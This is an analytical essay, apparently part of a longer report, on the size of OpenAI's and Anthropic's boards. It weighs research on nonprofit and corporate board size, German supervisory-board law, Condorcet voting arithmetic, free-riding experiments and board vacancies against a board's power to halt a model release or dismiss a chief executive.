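A yearly count can miss changes in board size during the year. For OpenAI's nonprofit, two consecutive annual returns would show nine directors at the end of 2022 and three at the end of 2023, but not the six-member board that removed Altman. The second return could have been filed as late as November 15, 2024, almost a year after the removal.

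Another part of the form lists everyone who served as a director at any time in the year. For OpenAI in 2023, that would be eleven people, so a careful reader would notice the turnover but not learn the dates. The form does not include the number of authorised seats, so a board with three vacancies looks the same as a full board with the same number of directors. To find vacancies, a reader needs the bylaws or an announcement that someone has left.

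### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

The table shows non-employee directors separately because chief executives seldom have a vote on nonprofit boards. In the 2017 survey, only 13% did.

| Board | Date | Authorised seats | Sitting directors | Known vacancies | Not employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI nonprofit | January 1, 2023 | Not public | 9 | None | 6 |
| OpenAI nonprofit | November 16, 2023 | Not public | 6 | 3 reported | 3 |
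| OpenAI nonprofit | December 31, 2023 | Not public | 3 | Unknown | 3 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Since September 2026 | Not public | 11 | None | 10 |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Since July 2026 | Not public | 9 | None | 8 |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

OpenAI's board was very small in November 2023 by any of these comparisons. It had six directors, about a third of the average for nonprofits with budgets of at least $10 million. Three of the six were outsiders, half as many as One Acre Fund has had on a board it deliberately keeps small.

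OpenAI's boards are now much closer to normal size. The Foundation has eleven directors, which is still fewer than the large-nonprofit average of 17.5 and one fewer than the smallest board Russell Reynolds Associates found among leading nonprofits. But eleven is also the average the firm found for Fortune 500 companies, the largest in America by revenue. The company has nine directors, which is in the usual range for American listed companies. According to *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, most companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of listed companies, have eight to ten directors, and those in the S&P 500, an index of large companies, typically have ten to twelve.

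Anthropic's board is small compared with those of public companies. *Surveys & Benchmarking*, from NACD, an American association of company directors, reports an average of 12 directors at the largest companies in the Russell 3000 and 8.8 at the smallest. Anthropic expected to be worth about $1.5 trillion when it sold its shares, but its board has seven seats, fewer than the average for the smallest companies. One seat is empty, so it has six directors, half the average for the largest companies.

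Many companies have small boards when they first sell shares and add directors later, so Anthropic's may grow. Two developers are too few to show what is typical of the industry. But a board of six or seven is a choice, since both companies have enough money to pay more directors and can find prominent people willing to serve.

### Whether wealthy nonprofits are a fair yardstick

Wealth alone is a poor guide to how many directors a nonprofit should have. From 2006 to 2021 the Gates Foundation had three trustees: Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and the investor Warren Buffett. Harvard University, whose endowment was of similar size in 2021, had thirteen people on its main governing board and about thirty more on a second board elected by alumni. Buffett left the foundation in June 2021, just after Gates and French Gates had announced their divorce. They were the only two trustees left, so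 any disagreement between them would have been a tie. The foundation added four more trustees in January 2022.

Universities and hospitals have large boards for reasons that mostly don't apply to AI developers. Their directors often give or raise money, and may represent alumni, local communities or sponsoring organisations. An AI developer raises its money from investors and customers. If it copied a university's board of thirty, many of the extra directors would have no obvious job, though some might represent members of the public affected by the technology.

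Large endowed foundations are a better match for the OpenAI Foundation because they don't need to raise donations either. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake in the company at about $130 billion in October 2025, well over twice the Gates Foundation's endowment in 2021. But the average of 13.5 directors in the 2017 survey comes from 111 foundations, most of them presumably far smaller. An ordinary foundation mostly makes grants, while the OpenAI Foundation also chooses the directors of one of the world's most valuable companies, which might require more people.

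Large listed companies are the closest comparison for Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC. They have similar legal duties to investors and similarly complicated businesses, and their directors do not need to raise donations. The comparison is imperfect because ordinary shareholders of a listed company can usually vote out a board they dislike, while a trust or foundation chooses most or all of the directors at Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC.

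Board committees are usually small. NACD reports an average of four directors on audit committees and slightly fewer on compensation and nominating committees. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is above these averages, with five members if nobody has left, but it also decides whether the company can release its main product, which audit committees don't usually do.

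## Does board size affect how well a board works?

OpenAI's boards are now close to the usual size for large companies, while Anthropic's is well below it. The difference matters only if board size affects how well a board does its job. Most researchers on this question compared board size with financial results, either donations and revenue at nonprofits or profits and market value at companies. Larger boards tend to go with better results at nonprofits and worse results at companies.

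### Nonprofits with larger boards raise more money

Olson (2000), in *Agency theory in the not-for-profit sector*, studied members of the Council of Independent Colleges, an association of private American colleges. When a college's board grew, its revenue and gift income later rose. They also rose after increases in the directors' average tenure and business experience. Because the boards grew first, the result is hard to dismiss as rich colleges attracting more trustees. But a college might recruit wealthy trustees ahead of a planned fundraising campaign, and the campaign would then explain both the larger board and the extra gifts.

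Callen, Klein and Tinkelman (2003) found that nonprofits with major donors on their boards did better on measures of efficiency, such as the share of spending that went on administration. Donors may watch closely how an organisation spends their money, or they may prefer to join organisations that already spend it well.

A much larger study of American charities, *Nonprofit boards* (Aggarwal, Evans and Nanda, 2012), found that charities with more programmes had more directors. Charities with larger boards also raised more money and spent more on programmes, but had less commercial revenue and a weaker link between managers' pay and results. An earlier version, *Access, Board Size, and Incentives in Non-Profit Firms* (2006), used 70,524 annual observations from 24,027 charities. After allowing for organisation size, each extra programme was associated with about one extra director.

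Aggarwal and colleagues' explanation is that a founder gives people board seats in exchange for things the organisation cannot buy. For example, a museum might want a benefactor who knows many potential donors, and the benefactor might want the museum to promote a particular kind of art. If the benefactor joins the board, the museum gains access to those donors, but its manager has another goal to pursue.

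In their model, each of N directors cares about a different task, and the board pays the manager a bonus for output on every task. The bonus rate that maximises the combined payoff of board and manager is 1/(1 + k(N + 1)), where k is larger if the manager dislikes risk or effort more, or if results depend more on luck. With k at 0.1, the rate falls from 0.83 with one director to 0.63 with five and 0.5 with nine. The manager works less hard on each task as the rate falls, but the founder may still gain if the new directors contribute enough.

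This is a reason for a board with one overriding mission to stay small, because the model's extra directors bring extra goals.

More recent work suggests that a few well-chosen people account for some of the apparent benefit of a large board. Wang and Elfenbein (2026), in *Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards*, followed 5,442 nonprofits that appointed a business executive after at least two years without one. Contributions rose by about 12% relative to those at similar nonprofits that appointed other kinds of directors. Both groups added directors, so the difference came from who joined rather than board size.

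*Association Between Board and Organizational Performance Among Nonprofit Foundations in China* (2024) found that larger boards were associated with better performance, mainly financial, at 203 foundations. The data came from a single year, so they cannot show whether the larger boards or the better results came first.

### Why money is a poor test of guarding a mission

If a board delays a profitable AI model because it might be dangerous, the company's revenue falls. A study that measured performance by revenue would count the delay as a failure even if it prevented a disaster, and would rate a board that approved everything well until something went wrong.

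Financial outcomes are an imperfect measure of a nonprofit's performance, but Wang and Elfenbein used them partly because social impact is hard to define and harder to compare across fields. They also found that the wording of mission statements changed modestly after a business executive joined, which could be an early sign of a change in purpose or just better drafting.

Another common measure is the programme ratio, the share of a charity's spending that goes to its mission rather than to administration and fundraising. At an AI developer, training a dangerous model and testing it for dangers could both count as programme spending, so the ratio would not distinguish a careful organisation from a reckless one. A board that paid for its own lawyers and investigators might lower the ratio.

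Charities also report these figures themselves. *Research Note* (2026), on the quality of nonprofits' Form 990 tax returns, points out that the data are unaudited. Harris and colleagues, in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations*, cite evidence that some charities that raise funds report no fundraising costs, which makes them look more efficient.

The programme ratio is somewhat informative. Harris and colleagues compared 764 reports of theft or misuse of a charity's assets with 764 similar charities that reported none. The charities that had lost assets spent an average of 75.6% on programmes, against 78.5% in the comparison group. The difference is real but small, and theft is a much narrower problem than neglect of a mission. The study examined eleven governance measures, which did not include board size. Outside audits were among the measures most strongly linked to a lower risk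 of theft.

Success at fundraising could be a sign of weak oversight. O'Regan and Oster's study of New York City nonprofits, *Does the Structure and Composition of the Board Matter?* (2005), found some evidence that executives use their influence to steer boards towards fundraising and away from monitoring. A large board full of donors might therefore raise a lot of money but ask the chief executive few hard questions.

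Research on dismissals at nonprofits also focuses on finances. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) describes a study of 998 organisations in which a 20% fall in spending over three years made a change of executive 50% more likely, but argues that budgets often fall for reasons outside an executive's control. *Board Capture in the Nonprofit Sector?* (2025) examines executives who keep their jobs for a long time despite poor finances, and suggests that directors' lack of expertise may contribute. Neither study covers dismissing an executive when the organisation's finances are excellent, which an AI developer's board might need to do.

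### Companies with smaller boards tend to be worth more

The best-known company study, Yermack's *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (1996), covers 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. Companies with smaller boards had a higher Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. They also had better financial ratios, and their chief executives faced stronger incentives from pay and the threat of dismissal.

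An earlier version, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors*, used a larger sample of 792 companies. Company value fell as boards grew from four directors to ten, almost exactly the range that matters for AI developers, and then levelled off. If the pattern were causal, going from six directors to nine would matter more than going from twelve to fifteen.

Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells (1998) found a similar pattern among 879 Finnish companies, most of them far smaller than Yermack's, which makes it less likely that the result is limited to large American companies. *Does Board Size Matter?* (Jenter, Schmid and Urban, 2023) lists other studies that found a negative relationship in Britain, Switzerland, Denmark, Malaysia and Singapore. It also lists studies that found no clear relationship in the Netherlands and South Korea, and a positive one among Australian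 companies and American banks.

Companies seem to prefer smaller boards too. Jenter and colleagues cite evidence that American companies with more than ten directors are much more likely to shrink their boards than to enlarge them. When several countries introduced quotas for women directors, most companies replaced men instead of adding seats. But this preference does not show that small boards oversee managers better, since managers may have helped to choose the size.

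Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008) argued that complex companies need more advice and therefore benefit from larger boards. *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (2025), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post in which Loughran, McDonald and Yang summarize their own research, describes a newer test covering more than 75,000 company-years from 1995 to 2022. They measured complexity by counting uses of 53 words, such as "lawsuit" and "derivatives", in annual reports.

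Companies with complex accounting, hedging, international business or organisation tended to have larger boards, while those with complex finance or legal affairs had smaller ones. On average, companies with larger boards had a lower Tobin's Q. Large boards compared better on this measure at companies with complex accounting, hedging or organisation, and worse at those with complex finance.

The explanation in the CLS Blue Sky Blog is that larger boards give broader advice and smaller ones monitor more closely. An AI developer needs both. Its international operations would point to a larger board, but its exposure to lawsuits and its closely guarded secrets would point to a smaller one. If the board's most important decision is whether to stop a release or dismiss the chief executive, its work is closer to monitoring than to advising.

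Companies choose the size of their boards, which weakens all of these comparisons. A company in trouble may add directors to help rescue it, so the bad results would come before the large board. A founder with a strong business may also keep a small board because investors have no reason to demand more seats.

Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012) studied about 6,000 American companies from 1991 to 2003, allowing for the possibility that a company's past performance influences its current board. They used earlier values of board structure and performance to try to separate cause from effect, and the relationship between the two disappeared. Such methods can miss a modest effect, so this does not prove that board size has none, but it makes the simple correlations much less persuasive.

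### A natural experiment in Germany

German law provides a better test because it forces some companies to have larger boards than they want. Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a separate supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Since 1976, the law has required at least 12 supervisory board members at companies with 2,000 to 10,000 employees in Germany, 16 at those with 10,000 to 20,000, and 20 at those with more. A company with 10,100 German employees therefore needs four more supervisory board members than one with 9,900, though the two may otherwise be similar.

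Jenter and colleagues compared companies on either side of the 10,000-employee threshold between 1987 and 2016. The median board had 12 directors below the threshold and 16 above it. The researchers fitted one trend line to the profits of companies below the threshold and another to the profits of those above it, then measured the gap between the lines at the threshold. This removes any gradual effect of having more employees. They used profits from two years later to give companies time to change their boards and the new boards time to have an effect.

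Return on assets, a company's annual profit before interest and tax as a share of its assets, was 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points lower just above the threshold. The average was about 7%, so the difference is a third to a half of the average return. Tobin's Q was about 0.2 lower, against an average of 1.35.

Some companies below the threshold already had large boards, and a few above it did not, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of having at least 16 directors by only 33 to 42 percentage points. Dividing the fall in profit by that increase gives an estimate of the effect of the larger board itself, which was a fall of 4.9 to 6.2 percentage points in a wider sample of companies with 5,000 to 15,000 German employees. Jenter and colleagues urge caution about this figure because the sample is small. I am even more sceptical, because the figure implies that four extra directors destroy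 most of an average company's profit.

A second test compared larger and smaller companies before and after the law was introduced. Among 38 companies with more than 10,000 employees, the median board grew from 13 directors in 1975 to 20 in 1978. At 38 smaller companies, it grew from 9 to 12. Return on assets fell by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points more at the larger companies than at the smaller ones between the period before the law and the period after it took full effect. This test used net profit, which averaged only about 2% of assets, so the estimated loss is again suspiciously large.

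The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Jenter and colleagues repeated the first test at eight other employee numbers where the legal requirements did not change, and found no significant fall in profit at any of them. Companies also did not cluster just below 10,000 employees, as they might have if managers were limiting staff numbers to avoid a bigger board. But the main sample contains only 67 companies, and managers have some control over how many people they employ.

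The law also slightly changes who sits on the board. Employee representatives hold half the seats on both sides of the threshold, but trade unions get two of those seats whether the board has 12 members or 16, so their share of the board falls from a sixth to an eighth. This change is probably too small to explain the results, but it means the test does not isolate size perfectly.

Companies with larger boards had lower profit margins, and investors reacted worse when these companies announced acquisitions. When Jenter and colleagues left out companies that had crossed the threshold in the previous three years, the estimated loss grew to between 3.7 and 6.3 percentage points, which suggests that the underperformance was not just a temporary effect of adjusting to new members.

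For a board whose main power is dismissal, the most relevant result concerns chief executives. Yermack later told the Wall Street Journal that the threat of dismissal for poor performance declines significantly as boards grow, according to NYU Stern's *Prof. David Yermack on the connection between a company's success* (2014). But at the German companies, chief executives left at similar rates on both sides of the threshold, and above it their departures were no less sensitive to profits.

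That is weak evidence against Yermack, however. The main German sample had 306 annual observations with data on chief executives, and about 9% of them, or roughly 28, involved a change of chief executive. With so few departures, some of which may have been retirements, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of board size on dismissals.

### More votes, more mistakes to cancel out

The best theoretical argument for a larger board comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

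The table assumes that each director is right 60% of the time about whether the board should act, that everyone attends, that a majority decides and that a tied motion fails.

| Directors | Votes needed | Chance of passing a motion that is right | Chance of passing a motion that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 3 | 48% | 18% |
| 5 | 3 | 68% | 32% |
| 6 | 4 | 54% | 18% |
| 7 | 4 | 71% | 29% |
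| 8 | 5 | 59% | 17% |
| 9 | 5 | 73% | 27% |

Tripling a board from three directors to nine raises its chance of making a correct decision by less than nine percentage points. Losing one director from an odd-numbered board can make a larger difference, because ties become possible. When a board of seven falls to six, its chance of passing a correct motion drops from 71% to 54%, and its chance of passing a wrong one drops from 29% to 18%. The vacancy makes the board less likely to approve any change, which is good or bad depending on the motion.

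If motions are equally likely to be right or wrong, a six-member board makes the correct decision 68% of the time, the same as a five-member board, though the two boards make different mistakes.

Supermajority rules have a stronger effect than any of these changes in size. OpenAI reportedly requires two thirds of its eight non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive, which means six votes. If each director is right 60% of the time, the board would reach six votes in 32% of cases where dismissal is justified and 5% of cases where it is not. These figures assume that directors vote without discussing the matter first. In practice they would discuss it, and good evidence could persuade several of them at once.

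Condorcet's result also reverses when each director is more likely to be wrong than right. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time. Directors could be wrong this often if the chief executive controls what the board hears, or if nobody in the industry has seen the danger before. Adding directors who rely on the same misleading report would make the board more confident without making it more accurate.

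Shared errors weaken the case for a larger board even if directors are usually right. Suppose each director is right 60% of the time and the majority decides. Half the time all the directors rely on the same source and vote the same way, and the other half they judge independently. A board of nine would then be right about 67% of the time and a board of three about 62%, which is half the advantage the larger board would have if directors always judged independently. A new director with a separate source of information could improve decisions more than three who depend on management's slides.

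### Effort and coordination in larger groups

Members of larger groups are also more tempted to let others do the work, which is known as free riding. A director who skips the papers before a meeting may well affect the outcome on a board of three, but on a board of fifteen can assume that somebody else has read them. Jenter and colleagues also mention coordination problems and the difficulty of finding enough good directors to fill the extra seats.

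Small losses of this kind can cancel the gain from extra votes. In Condorcet's model, nine directors who are each right a little under 58% of the time do no better than five who are each right 60% of the time. A few unread reports would be enough to cause that drop in accuracy.

Psychologists have measured free riding in experiments. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) asked students to clap and shout as loudly as they could, alone and in groups. Pairs produced 71% of the noise expected from their members' solo efforts, groups of four 51% and groups of six 40%. Part of the loss came from poor coordination, since people shouting together do not peak at the same moment. In a second experiment, students shouted alone but believed that five others were shouting with them. They produced 74% of their solo noise, a loss that poor coordination could not explain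 because nobody else was shouting.

Shouting is a simple physical task, and nobody could tell how loud each student was. But directors' names appear in the minutes, and they can face lawsuits and public criticism. That should reduce free riding, although it is much easier to record how a director voted than how carefully they prepared.

An experiment on problem solving is closer to a board's work. Laughlin, Hatch, Silver and Boh (2006) asked students, alone or in groups of two to five, to solve a code in which letters stood for numbers. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer attempts than pairs did, and fewer than the best of the same number of people working alone. Groups of five did no better than groups of three. The puzzle had one correct answer that members could demonstrate to each other, so a few capable people may have been enough. Directors who disagree about whether to trust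 a chief executive can't settle the question with such a proof, so more viewpoints might help.

In another classic experiment, Darley and Latané (1968) had students join a discussion over an intercom, during which one speaker seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

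A larger group may still be as likely to raise an alarm as one person. If five people each had an independent 31% chance of acting, at least one would do so 84% of the time, about as often as a person alone. But a board needs a majority to make a decision, and the chance that at least three of the five would act is only about 18%, unless the first one persuades others to join. A board of any size may therefore depend heavily on having one director who is willing to start the process.

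Organising a dismissal in secret also becomes harder as boards grow. A director who wants to remove the chief executive must win over three colleagues on a board of six and seven on a board of fifteen. If each colleague has a 10% chance of warning the chief executive, the plan stays secret 73% of the time on the smaller board and 48% on the larger one. Whether that counts against the larger board depends on whether the dismissal is justified, since a warning could also save a good chief executive from a hasty decision.

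### Little direct evidence on vacancies

Studies of board size compare boards that have settled at different sizes. A seven-seat board with one vacancy may work quite differently from a board designed for six, because its members expect a newcomer, it can have tied votes that the seventh seat was meant to prevent, and someone has an interest in who fills the seat.

Most data sets cannot distinguish a board that is small by design from one with unfilled seats, because they count only the directors in office. In the German study, Jenter and colleagues still counted a board of 16 as large if it fell to 15 for one year and then recovered. That is sensible for studying lasting differences in size, but it removes the changes that a study of vacancies would need.

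Sudden deaths of directors come closest to an experiment, because a company does not choose when they happen. In *The value of independent directors*, Nguyen and Nielsen (2010) found that share prices fell by an average of 0.85% after an independent director died unexpectedly. Investors evidently thought that individual directors mattered. But the fall reflects both the loss of a particular person and the effects of an empty seat, which investors would normally expect the company to fill. It also measures the loss to shareholders, which might have little to do with a public mission.

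The harm done by leaving a seat empty for six months instead of two is largely unmeasured. The even-numbered Chinese boards that He and Luo studied had weaker oversight, but some of them may have been even-numbered for years. To measure the effect of delay, a researcher would need the number of authorised seats, the dates when each became vacant and was filled, and a record of the decisions made in between. Comparing companies that lost a director to sudden death with similar companies that did not would help separate the effect of the vacancy from the effect of whatever makes directors resign.

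Slightly more evidence exists on the risk of filling seats in a hurry. Jenter and colleagues looked at 31 German companies that rose above the 10,000-employee threshold and generally had to find more directors. The new directors were more likely than existing board members to hold at least three directorships, and less likely to have executive experience or a doctorate. These differences seemed larger than when companies appointed directors at other times, possibly because companies that crossed the threshold could not wait for better candidates. None of the differences was statistically significant, so they are at most a hint that deadlines lower the quality of appointments. Replacing one director would also be easier than suddenly having to find four.

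### What applies to an AI developer's board

The fundraising studies have the least to offer because the boards they cover do a different job. Extra directors may bring donors to a college or a museum, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not depend on their directors for money. The boards are comparable in size, though. *Female leaders and board performance in member‐serving nonprofit organizations* (2020) reports that the charities in the 2012 study had a median of ten directors, and many of those boards were as small as an AI developer's.

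The German estimate comes from supervisory boards, which appoint, oversee and replace managers, much as an AI developer's board does. But the study compares boards of about 12 with boards of about 16, so it cannot show whether a board of nine works better than one of six. It would be more relevant to a proposal to give an AI developer twenty directors, though it measures profit rather than how well a board serves a mission.

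Yermack's results fit AI developers better, particularly the ones on dismissal and on boards of four to ten. They suggest that a board of six or seven could be more willing to remove a chief executive than a board twice the size. But the dismissals he studied followed poor results for shareholders, and an AI developer's directors might have to dismiss someone whom investors and employees admire, as OpenAI's did in 2023. A board that is quick to dismiss a chief executive over falling profits may not be willing to do so when it would mean sacrificing rising profits.

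The research on complexity is of limited use. Directors who must judge whether an AI system is safe to release may need knowledge of security, biology and machine learning, and three people are unlikely to have all of it. This is a reason to avoid a very small board, but not a strong reason to have a large one, because a board can also hire independent experts without giving them votes.

I expect the findings on free riding, shared errors and ties to carry over to boards most reliably, because these problems can affect any group that votes. I am less sure that the effects would be the same size. Students in a laboratory had little at stake and did not know each other, whereas directors may have worked together for years and may owe their seats to the same person. Directors voting on a dismissal are also unlikely to make the independent judgements that Condorcet assumed, because they all know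 which side the chief executive is on.

OpenAI's experience in 2023 cannot settle the question either, because it is one case and several things about the board changed at once. Data on boards like these will probably remain scarce. If ten AI developers changed chief executives at the German companies' rate of 9% a year, there would be about nine changes in a decade, and perhaps none would concern the mission. Decisions to halt a major release could be just as rare, and outsiders might never learn that a board had considered halting one and decided against it.
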